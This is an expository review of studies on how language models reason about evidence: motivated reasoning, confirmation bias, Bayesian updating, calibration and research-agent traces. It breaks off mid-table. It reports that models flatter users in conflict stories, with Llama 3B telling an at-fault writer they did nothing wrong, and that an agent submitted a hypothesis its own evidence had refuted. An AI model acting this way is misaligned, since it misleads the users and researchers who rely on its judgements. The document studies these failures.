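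These explanations suggest that the models judged whether the statement was what such a person would say instead of whether it was right. Germani and Spitale similarly interpret the effect as a procedural shortcut rather than hostility to Chinese people, though they add that post-training may have rewarded models for following official positions on sensitive subjects.

Models are sometimes right to take the author into account. Wu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that models need to consider a speaker's motives, for instance when a salesperson praises a product. But that reasoning can't justify the drop on Taiwan, because a Chinese citizen who supports independence is arguing against their own country's official position, which if anything makes the statement look more sincere.

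The experiment therefore shows a failure to judge a text on its content, at least in these models from 2024 and early 2025. It does not show motivated reasoning toward a particular conclusion. The effect was also uneven. It was absent on environmental topics, and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was Chinese.

### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking is a simpler case, because it needs only an outcome that someone would like. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) told models the probability of an event and then asked how likely it was. One prompt reported that, in 100 simulated trials, the average probability of drawing a blue ball from an urn was 50 percent. Other scenarios involved a hurricane, American football and the fictional sport quidditch. The study varied how good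 or bad the outcome would be, and whether the model answered without a role, imagined itself in the situation, or played a named character.

In the 50 percent condition, the models answered 50 percent when they had no role or when nothing was at stake. The four models in the first experiment showed a clear bias only in sport, and only when they played a character. As a football supporter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the chance of a very welcome result at 66.5 percent and of a very unwelcome one at 40 percent. For quidditch, DeepSeek-V3 answered 62.5 and 33 percent. None of the four showed the bias with the urn, although people show it in such abstract problems.

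When the stated probability of a very unwelcome outcome rose from 50 to 75 percent, DeepSeek-V3's estimate of that outcome fell from 33 to 26 percent. This doesn't look like wishful thinking, because even an optimist should consider the outcome more likely after reading the higher figure. The model may have calculated the chance of the opposite result, which would be 25 percent.

Stronger evidence should also leave less room for wishful thinking, but raising the number of simulated trials from 100 to 10,000 made no difference to the models' answers. Sample size similarly made no difference to GPT-4o's and Qwen 2.5's answers in the experiments on loss aversion.

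A second experiment tested ten models using only the urn. The researchers told the models to consider human biases and added that the character felt "really hopeful". Gemini 2.5 Pro then estimated 61.5 percent for welcome outcomes and 38.5 percent for unwelcome ones, and Claude 3 Opus estimated 65.7 and 35.5 percent. But these two models and GPT-4.5 also raised their estimates when the character had nothing to gain or lose. Wishful thinking can't explain that result, so the models were apparently responding to the word "hopeful" itself.

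### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

Several measurements from 2026 concern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The classic test is Peter Wason's from 1960. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover it. Many suspect "even numbers increasing by two" and try triples such as 8, 10, 12. The experimenter says that each one fits, because the actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, but participants would have to test a triple they expect to fail.

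In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this test to eleven combinations of model and setting, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen models with and without reasoning. They counted how many of a model's proposed triples contradicted its current guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of contradicting to confirming tests of 0.66 (about 40 percent of its tests contradicted its guess) and found the rule in 73 percent of games. Qwen3-8B with reasoning had a ratio of 0.15 (13 percent) and found the rule in 21 percent of games.

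The researchers then told the models to try a triple with opposite properties to the last one, or to look for two complementary rules at once. In the six combinations that used reasoning, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to about 56 percent. The models therefore had some ability to test their guesses more severely but did not fully use it without instructions, which is the difference between ability and disposition. Models fine-tuned to behave as if they had the instructions also did better on another rule-discovery test and corrected more of their mistakes in mathematics, which is some evidence of a general tendency.

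*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the original test. A game might begin with three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, finding the rule in 75 percent of games. It expected only 27 percent of its tests to confirm its guess. For models without reasoning, that share was between 66 and 82 percent, and the best of them found the rule in 41 percent of games. The correlation between this share and success was −0.78.

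Klayman and Ha showed in 1987, however, that a preference for confirming tests is not always a bias, because its value depends on how the guess relates to the rule. If the guess is too narrow, such as "mammals" when the rule is "animals", proposing a dog, a cat and a horse can't expose the mistake, because they all fit the rule too. But a confirming test can refute a guess that is too broad. Someone who guesses "animals" when the rule is "mammals" will learn of the mistake by proposing an eagle. Both experiments mostly used rules broader than the first guess, so they rewarded testing examples that don't fit the guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose such rules deliberately.

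More contradicting tests do not guarantee success. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B found the rule 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without reasoning, even though its ratio of contradicting to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The ratio describes how a model searches, and a good reasoner may learn more from each result.

A benchmark's labels can also be broader than what it measures. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias, one of which covers the evaluation of evidence and draws on research into confirmation bias. The questions for that family are about social stereotypes. A typical question describes people from different groups but doesn't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined. The models got 83 to 91 percent of these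 right, but we can infer little from this about how they treat evidence against their own conclusions.

These tests are useful for measuring whether a model looks for contrary evidence without being asked, which is central to open-minded thinking. They do not measure motivated reasoning, because none of them gives the model a reason to want its guess to be right.

### Three explanations for the mismatch

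Models may differ from people in the political studies because they have no wishes to distort their judgement. The urn experiment fits this explanation, since models that were given no role repeated the stated probability. But repeating a number from the prompt is easy, and a bias might still appear when the evidence is harder to interpret.

A second explanation is that models do respond to such cues, but in ways people don't. A cue that moves a person towards a party's position may make a model decline to answer, and an author's nationality may make it judge whether the author is typical of that nationality. Comparing models' average opinions with those of Democrats would miss the refusals and could misdescribe the effect of nationality.

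The third explanation is that the experiment never gave the models a motive. Being asked to justify a party affiliation matters to people who have a party and expect an awkward conversation, and telling people that a tax cut would affect them personally changes what they stand to gain. A model with no assigned identity has no party to defend, will never have the conversation, and pays no tax. Because the cues in the political studies depend on such memberships and interests, this seems the most likely explanation for their results.

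A match with the published results would also have been ambiguous, because the models could have learned those results in training. To choose between the explanations, researchers first need independent evidence that the cue made the model favour a conclusion. They can then test whether the model distorts the evidence.

### What could count as a motive

Assigning a role is the easiest way to give a model a motive, but the results are the hardest to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a football team's chances at 66.5 percent when it played a supporter and at 50 percent without the role. The difference shows that the model can imitate supporters' tendency to overrate their team's chances, but not that it has this bias itself.

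Pate and colleagues repeated the study of fracking and nanotubes after assigning some models the age, sex, income, party and ideology of invented participants. The answers changed but still did not resemble people's, with every correlation below 0.24. This shows that the models imitated the participants poorly, but it is not evidence that they reason impartially without an assigned persona.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, would distinguish less sharply between imitated and real motivated reasoning. They propose that people also act by completing patterns, working out what someone like them does in a situation. In their account of Kahan's experiment, a partisan calculates the correct ratios, finds that they contradict the group's view, and then produces a reason to dismiss them, such as that the cities were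 different to begin with. On this account, the partisan's identity can steer the reasoning without a separate desire. Similarly, a prompt that sets a goal of maximising profit shapes what the model writes next without making it want profit.

If they are right, a model with a partisan identity could engage in motivated reasoning in the same sense as a person. But they distinguish patterns stored in the weights from patterns supplied by the context. A bias that depends on an identity in the prompt disappears when the prompt changes, so it is not a disposition of the model itself.

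The user's approval is another possible motive, because post-training often rewards answers that people like. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) stated a user's belief and then asked six models a yes-or-no question about it. They balanced the beliefs and questions so that a model unaffected by the user's opinion would side with it half the time. The models sided with it in 47 to 57 percent of cases. When instead asked for reasons supporting or challenging the belief, they answered in the requested direction in 59 to 84 percent of cases. Stating the user's opinion alone therefore had little effect here, and following an explicit request is closer to obedience than to motivated reasoning.

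Preferences built into the weights by training are the most promising candidate for a source of motivated reasoning, because they could persist across roles and users. DeepSeek Reasoner may have one on Taiwan. It rated a statement supporting independence at 50 percent when the prompt named no author, but at 0 percent when the prompt attributed such a statement to DeepSeek Reasoner itself. In its reasoning trace, it weighed the quality of the argument against the Chinese government's position. However, this is a single example selected by the researchers, and the prompt again supplied the identity.

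Self-reports alone can't establish such a preference. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that models' reported motivation was related to their behaviour and varied between kinds of task. But being motivated to do a task is different from preferring a particular result. A scientist can be keen to run an experiment without caring which hypothesis it supports.

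For a better test, a researcher could first find a conclusion that a model favours across many prompts with no assigned role. Suppose a model trained to be cautious reliably prefers to call new drugs dangerous. The researcher could show it the four counts from Kahan's skin-cream problem twice, once labelled so that the drug helps and once with the labels swapped so that it harms. The model might calculate correctly when the result matched the conclusion it favoured and use the shortcut when it did not. If it showed no such difference for drugs it had no view on, the gap would be hard to explain as role-play or obedience. The researcher would still have to measure how likely the model thought each result was beforehand, to rule out prior belief as the explanation.

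## How models update beliefs, scored against probability theory

To distinguish the effect of a motive from that of a prior belief, a researcher has to know what the model believed before it saw the evidence and how far the evidence should have changed that belief. Bayes' theorem provides a formula for calculating the size of that change.

### Bayes' rule and the Brier score

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

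posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Suppose a chemist thinks a new catalyst has a 50 percent chance of working, or odds of 1 to 1. A test comes out positive for 80 percent of catalysts that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so her new probability is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. A second, independent positive result would bring it to 94 percent. She would be reacting too little if she stayed at 50 percent after the first result, and too much if she jumped to 99 percent.

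This standard comes from probability theory, so researchers don't need a human questionnaire or a human average. The model doesn't have to describe itself, and researchers don't have to establish that an item means the same thing to people and machines. But Bayes' rule determines only how far a belief should move from its starting point, which researchers must get some other way, and outside textbook problems nobody knows the exact probability of the evidence. The studies below work around these problems in different ways.

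One way to score a model's beliefs is to compare its stated probabilities with what turned out to be true. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

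The Brier score rewards a model for stating the probability it believes. If a claim has a 70 percent chance of being true, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for stating 1 and 0.25 for stating 0.5. The score also rewards distinguishing true claims from false ones, which calibration alone does not require. When half of all claims are true, always stating 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

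### The Martingale Score

A rational reasoner cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction. If the chemist expected the test to make her more confident on average, she should be more confident already. At a prior of 50 percent, a positive result takes her to 80 percent and a negative one to 20 percent. The two results are equally likely, so her average posterior is 50 percent. At a prior of 80 percent, a positive result has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and takes her to 94 percent, while a negative one takes her to 50 percent. Her average posterior is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50, or 80 percent, the same as her prior.

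Mathematicians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a measurement that doesn't require knowing the right answers. For each of many questions, they record a model's prior belief *b* and the change in belief Δ*b*, and fit a straight line:

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁ × *b* + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, the covariance of Δ*b* and *b* divided by the variance of *b*. If the expected change is zero at every prior, the covariance is zero, and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, in which beliefs systematically move further in the direction they already leaned.

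For example, suppose three questions have priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and changes of −0.05, 0 and +0.05. The average prior is 0.5 and the average change is 0. Multiplying each prior's difference from the average prior by the corresponding change and adding the products gives (−0.3)(−0.05) + 0 + (0.3)(0.05) = 0.03. The squared differences of the priors add up to 0.09 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.18. The score is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

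The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models in three domains. The models forecast events from prediction sites, judged contested opinions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept it. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The prior was the model's belief at the start of the reasoning, and the posterior was its belief at the end. The published scores, however, are per step and could add up over a long chain.

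With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had positive scores. The table averages the six models' scores by domain and instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No instruction | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

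In forecasting, the instructions had the expected effect. In paper review, telling models to stick to their existing belief should have produced the most entrenchment, but it produced the only three negative scores in the 54 combinations, so the measure may not capture the same thing in every domain. Debate largely removed the effect in forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

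### Entrenchment or justified confidence?

A positive score can arise without biased reasoning. The martingale property describes what reasoners should expect given their own beliefs, but the regression uses what happened on a set of real questions. The expected and actual results agree only if the first answers were calibrated.

Suppose a model starts out underconfident. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to claims that are true 80 percent of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20 percent of the time. Careful reasoning then moves these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, matching the actual frequencies. The changes are +0.2 and −0.2, so the Martingale Score is 2, far above anything He and colleagues observed, even though the reasoning improved the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16. The Martingale Score can also miss violations. A model that adds 0.1 to every probability violates the martingale property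 on every question, but its slope, and therefore its score, is zero.

The best defence of the measure is its link to accuracy. In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, even after adjusting for model, prompt and reasoning method. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. If the positive scores came mostly from correcting underconfidence, higher scores should not have accompanied worse forecasts. But He and colleagues found no such link in paper review, and it can't be tested on contested opinions, which have no correct answers. They also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so the drift did not make reasoning harmful overall.

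The slope may also reflect how belief was measured. Because models' stated confidence is often unreliable, GPT-4o acted as an independent observer, reading each chain of reasoning and assigning a probability after every step. A judge that starts near 50 percent and becomes more confident as it reads one-sided arguments would itself produce a positive slope. Two people who each rated about 20 problems gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations suggest that GPT-4o put the ratings in the right order, but they don't show that its scale was right, and the slope depends on scale.

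The step-by-step results are reasonable evidence that these models have a small bias when forecasting. The bias may be smaller in current models, since DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the main comparison trained specifically to reason at length, was clearly less prone to it than the others.

### Weighing results from biology

He and colleagues studied what happens while a model reasons without receiving new evidence between steps. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* examines how models respond to new evidence. It introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark that the company Edison Scientific built from published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

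Each of the 96,000 or so problems contains a hypothesis that one particular experiment tested directly. The researchers hold that experiment back, show the model up to 16 other results, and ask for the probability that the hidden experiment supported the hypothesis. In one problem, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model learns that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin line. The other four results concern different drugs. (The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.)

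To measure how strongly a model reacts to each result, the researchers compute the weight of evidence implied by its change of mind:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before).

Belief updates are measured in decibans, which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so multiplying the odds by a given factor counts the same whatever probability the model started from. A move from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the odds from 1 to 4, and 10 × log₁₀(4) is about 6 decibans. A move from 0.8 to 0.94 is also about 6 decibans, though it covers only 14 percentage points instead of 30.

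On average, all the models tested raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. The direction of these updates was sensible, but their size was less so. To assess size, the researchers sorted the updates from smallest to largest and checked how often the hypotheses were true. Suppose a model makes updates of 6 decibans, which multiply its odds by 4, but the odds that those hypotheses are true are only twice the odds for hypotheses where it hardly moved. Doubling the odds is 3 decibans, so the slope is 3 / 6 = 0.5. A slope below 1 indicates overreaction, and a slope above 1 indicates underreaction.

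Every model had a slope below 1, meaning its updates were larger than the outcomes justified. The lowest slope was 0.13, for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, two of the leading models of summer 2026, overreacted less.

The slope somewhat exaggerates the problem, as the researchers acknowledge. If a model's probability is 0.6 in one run and, by chance, 0.7 in the next, the difference counts as an update of almost 2 decibans, even if the new result had no effect. This noise lowers the slope because it is unrelated to the truth. But noise can't explain the whole problem, because a version of Qwen3 that computes its probability without random sampling still had a slope of 0.41.

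The calculation also leaves out every case in which the stated probability did not change. These made up 68 percent of the updates for the model with the best slope, 0.89. A model could ignore most results and still get a perfect slope if it reacted correctly to the rest. Ignored evidence, which is common in the working records of research agents, therefore needs a separate count.

### Good rankings, poor probabilities

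The table shows how well the models' probabilities matched the outcomes. "Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Ibis0 is Edison Scientific's name for three versions of Qwen3-30B that it trained on these problems.

| Forecaster | Ranking | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
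| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses well above chance, yet their Brier scores were worse than always answering 0.5 would give. The two results are compatible. If half the hypotheses are true, a forecaster who gives 0.3 to every true one and 0.1 to every false one ranks them perfectly, but has a Brier score of (0.49 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.25, the same as always answering 0.5.

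The models' probabilities were too low in much the same way. The researchers selected the hypotheses in EDB-Bio so that half are true. Most drugs don't affect most genes, so a biologist who didn't know about the selection would probably also start with a low probability. Telling the models to assume a prior of 0.5 improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

The last column of the table shows the scores after the researchers corrected each model's scale. In each field, they used half of the outcomes to fit two numbers, one to stretch the log-odds and one to shift them, and applied both to the other half. Claude Opus 5 then scored 0.20, better than the reasoning version of Ibis0. Most of its failure was therefore due to scale, which anyone with enough past outcomes can correct. Even before the correction, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.20 on genetic variants, but it scored 0.34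 on drugs and gene activity.

Edison Scientific trained two of the Ibis0 models with a reward of 1 minus the squared error, which favors honest probabilities. The third model, a classifier, outputs a number directly instead of writing it. To test what carried over to new subjects, the researchers trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on a third. These classifiers achieved 58 to 86 percent of full training's improvement in the calibration part of the Brier score, but almost none of its improvement in the part that measures how well a model tells true hypotheses from false ones.

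Even the apparent transfer of calibration may only reflect a learned base rate. Half the hypotheses in each of the three fields are true, so a model could have learned that proportion in two fields and applied it to the third, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing the model on a field where 10 percent of hypotheses are true would show whether it had learned to judge evidence or only to centre its answers around 50 percent.

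### Entrenched and overreacting

Models cling to their first opinion and also overreact to new results. These findings are compatible because the first concerns further reasoning about an existing opinion, while the second concerns the response to new evidence. The Martingale Score measures whether the starting belief predicts the direction of a change, and the slope in EDB-Bio compares the size of a change with what the outcomes justify.

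Counting the same evidence more than once could produce both the drift and the overreaction. Suppose a model reads a result that should move it from 50 to 80 percent, then reasons in three steps that only restate the result. If it treats each restatement as slightly new evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, it ends at odds of 4 × 1.5³ = 13.5, or 93 percent. It has drifted from 80 percent further in the direction it already leaned, and its total update from 50 percent is 11 decibans instead of 6.

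This explanation is speculative, because neither study applied both measures to the same models and questions. It also doesn't easily explain Qwen3's results on EDB-Bio. If reasoning mainly inflated confidence, Qwen3 should have done worse with reasoning than without, but its Brier scores and rankings were better with reasoning.

The researchers tested whether models combine evidence consistently. They showed the models a supporting result, an equally strong contrary one, and then both together. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the separate effects. The discrepancy was 7.5 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, 0.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6-Sol. The latter two models are therefore fairly coherent in this respect, even though their probabilities are badly scaled. The Ibis0 classifier, which had the best Brier score, was much less coherent than either (4.2 decibans)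 and gave extra weight to a strong result when it came first.

### Problems with an exact answer

Coin flips avoid uncertainty about how strong the evidence is. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the results of up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and asked them to predict the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 16 / 22, or 73 percent.

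The models updated in the right direction, and larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly. But small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger models' estimates frequently moved too far towards 0 or 100. Overreaction therefore occurs outside biology too, and it can persist in larger models. Small models also gave visibly different answers when they received all the flips in one message instead of one at a time.

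In a second task, the models saw a person's film ratings, had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was, and then predicted the person's rating for another film. Llama 70B was closer than Llama 3B to the correct probabilities for the type of viewer, with a distance of 45 compared with 61 on a scale from 0 to 100. It was further from the correct probabilities for the rating, with a distance of 53 compared with 28. Some distance was unavoidable because the models knew only each type's average ratings, while the exact calculation used the full distributions, but this does not explain why the larger model did worse on the rating. Llama 70B apparently inferred the type of viewer more accurately but did not use that information well when predicting the rating.

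The same gap appeared in medical triage. The larger models often recognised whether a patient was exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but did not reliably adjust their assessment of urgency. Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, the models misclassified 54 to 95 percent of urgent cases, depending on the model, often as emergencies.

### Taking the user's side

Samanta and colleagues also tested for bias towards the user. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In the passive version, the tested model read the story in pieces. In the active version, another model played the writer and told the story in conversation, while the tested model replied as an adviser.

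Models in conversation gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault. The difference was largest early on, and in the larger models it shrank as damaging facts came out. The models became less accurate when the writer was at fault and more accurate when the writer wasn't, so for most of them the overall error hardly changed, which hid the bias.

This result fits the idea that the user's approval is one motive for biased reasoning in models, but it has other explanations. The simulated writer rephrased the facts, sometimes with self-blame or grievance, so the wording was not identical. The tested model's own replies also stayed in the conversation. Llama 3B, for example, reassured an apologetic writer who was at fault that they had done nothing wrong. After such a reply, a model may lean towards the same verdict merely to stay consistent. Researchers could separate these causes by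 keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones.

The final verdict did not clearly depend on whether the simulated writer was self-critical or defensive. However, self-critical writers received more reassurance in the replies, and defensive writers received more sympathy, to the other party's disadvantage.

### Consistency with the model's own probabilities

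Researchers can also apply Bayes' rule without any outside standard. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took every quantity in the formula from the model itself. In one example, the two hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers read off how probable the model considers each author before the remark, how probable it considers the remark given each author, and how probable it considers each author after the remark. For a consistent reasoner,

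odds after / odds before = P(remark if Austen) / P(remark if Shakespeare),

where the odds are those of Austen against Shakespeare.

Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the logarithms of the two sides ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Consistency rose with model size, correlating at 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

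Yet all the models updated too little. For that Qwen model, the actual change was on average 0.48 times the change that its own probabilities implied, measured in logarithms. If it considered the remark four times as likely from an Austen reader, it multiplied the odds by only 4^0.48, or about 1.9, and moved from 50 to 66 percent instead of 80. (A number below 1 means underreaction here but overreaction in EDB-Bio, because EDB-Bio divides the justified change by the actual one.)

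The conflict with EDB-Bio is probably smaller than it looks. These models were trained only to predict text, without post-training, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters. Their probabilities are for exact phrases, so they also depend on how natural a phrase sounds. Imran and colleagues found that the shortfall was related to how improbable the evidence phrases were, which suggests that the method caused some of it. A model can also update consistently and still be wrong. For example, a model that wrongly associates Shakespeare with modern Sweden could update perfectly on a remark about Stockholm.

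### Results on either side of a threshold

Scientists often describe evidence with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This cutoff is arbitrary, so a result with p = 0.051 is almost as strong evidence as one with p = 0.049.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models know this. In one question, 52 percent of patients recovered with drug A and 44 percent with drug B. The models had to choose whether another patient would be more, less or equally likely to recover if given A instead of B, or whether this could not be determined. Without earlier evidence on the drugs, the Bayesian probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, where p is the p-value. That is 97.55 percent for p = 0.049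 and 97.45 percent for p = 0.051.

| Model | "More likely with A" at p = 0.049 | At p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 |

One could defend answering "cannot be determined" at either p-value, but not reversing the answer completely between them. Some models made this mistake even when asked only to describe the data. When told that one group of patients had lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always said that the first group had lived longer at p = 0.049, but never at p = 0.051. When the words "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study" were added to the answer choices, it was again correct 100 times out of 100. It could evidently compare two numbers, but without those words it habitually relied on whether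 p was below 0.05.

Earlier studies found the same habit in academic researchers, whose papers these models learned from. It did not reliably help to remind the models that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. When the prompt included the American Statistical Association's six principles, GPT-4o chose drug A 3 times out of 100 at p = 0.051, down from 31 without them.

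Claude 3 Haiku's perfect record may reflect a preference for the first option rather than better judgement, because the correct answer was option A in every question. The models are also old, mostly from 2024, and McShane and colleagues asked them to answer with only a letter. Current models might do better, especially if they reason first, although o3-mini was a reasoning model and still failed.

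### A disposition or a skill?

The Brier score and the ranking on EDB-Bio mainly measure knowledge of biology. A model that doesn't know which cell lines resemble each other can't tell true hypotheses from false ones, however fair-minded it is. The ability to tell them apart also did not carry over to a field the model wasn't trained on. The slope is a better candidate for measuring a disposition because it tracks how the model responds to evidence. But judging how strong a piece of evidence is also takes knowledge of the field, so a model that lacks this knowledge can appear to overreact.

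Tests of consistency depend least on knowledge. They check whether the order of results matters or whether two opposite results cancel out, which shows something about how a model handles evidence in general. They are also easy to repeat in other subjects, but so far EDB-Bio covers only biology, and its test with opposite results covers only two of the three fields.

The Martingale Scores provide the best available check on whether a tendency is general, because they cover the same six models in three unrelated domains. Without any instruction, the models that were most entrenched in one domain tended to be the most entrenched in the others, as would be expected if entrenchment were a disposition. The rank correlations were between 0.66 and 0.77. When the models were prompted to consider that they might be wrong, the correlations fell to between −0.14 and 0.43. With only six models, either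 pattern could be due to chance, and the same AI judge rated all the beliefs.

None of these scores shows motivated reasoning, because only the conversations about personal conflicts varied which conclusion the model might prefer. The scores also measure how a model treats evidence it is given, not how it looks for evidence. When EDB-Bio had models choose which experiment's result to see next, Ibis0 chose no better than the models without its training, although its probabilities were far better. It gained an advantage only when a separate program used those probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative.

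## What the working records of AI research agents show

A research agent does everyday parts of research, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting the result. It consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model writes the next step, the program carries it out (by running a simulation or searching a database, say), and the result goes back to the model. The loop produces a reasoning trace, a record of what the agent wrote, did and found. Because the agent isn't asked for its views on traits like open-mindedness, the trace may come closer than a questionnaire to showing what a model does unasked.

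### Coding a trace

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, recorded more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Four domains involved routine workflows, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required the agent to form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify the ions in a solution, or infer the layout of a hidden circuit. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, fell between these two groups. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120B.

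Claude Sonnet 4.5 also coded a sample of the traces. It labelled the steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and drew links between them, for example from a result to the judgement that relied on it. The researchers then searched the links for patterns. Evidence counts as "not taken up" if no link leads from it to a later step.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify an unknown compound from a spectrum in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it.

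| What the agent did or found | Code |
|---|---|
| Proposed that the compound was an isopropyl ester | Hypothesis |
| Simulated the spectrum of that ester | Test |
| Got a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum showed three | Evidence |
| Wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgement, contradicting the hypothesis |
| Wrote that simulations can have errors and that the overall evidence still fitted | Judgement |
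| Submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer | Commitment |

The agent does not update its view anywhere in the trace. Its excuse is also poor chemistry, because the structure determines the number of hydrogens, even though a simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place.

Overall, agents left some evidence unused in 68 percent of traces and never updated a hypothesis in 71 percent. They revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26 percent. They made a claim they never tested in 53 percent, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7 percent.

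Unused evidence was most common in the routine workflows (82 percent of traces), followed by synthesis planning (66 percent) and the hypothesis-driven tasks (60 percent). Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in much the same way whatever the task demands. The lower rate in the hypothesis-driven tasks could indicate some adaptation, but untested claims were more common than average in those tasks, at 63 percent.

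### What the percentages count

The 68 percent is the share of traces that contain ignored evidence, not the share of evidence that was ignored. If an agent ignored 5 percent of its results at random, it would ignore at least one result in 23 percent of traces with 5 results and in 79 percent of traces with 30. Agents that gather more results will therefore look worse on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and tended to use its tools most, yet it had the highest rate of unused evidence.

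| Share of traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
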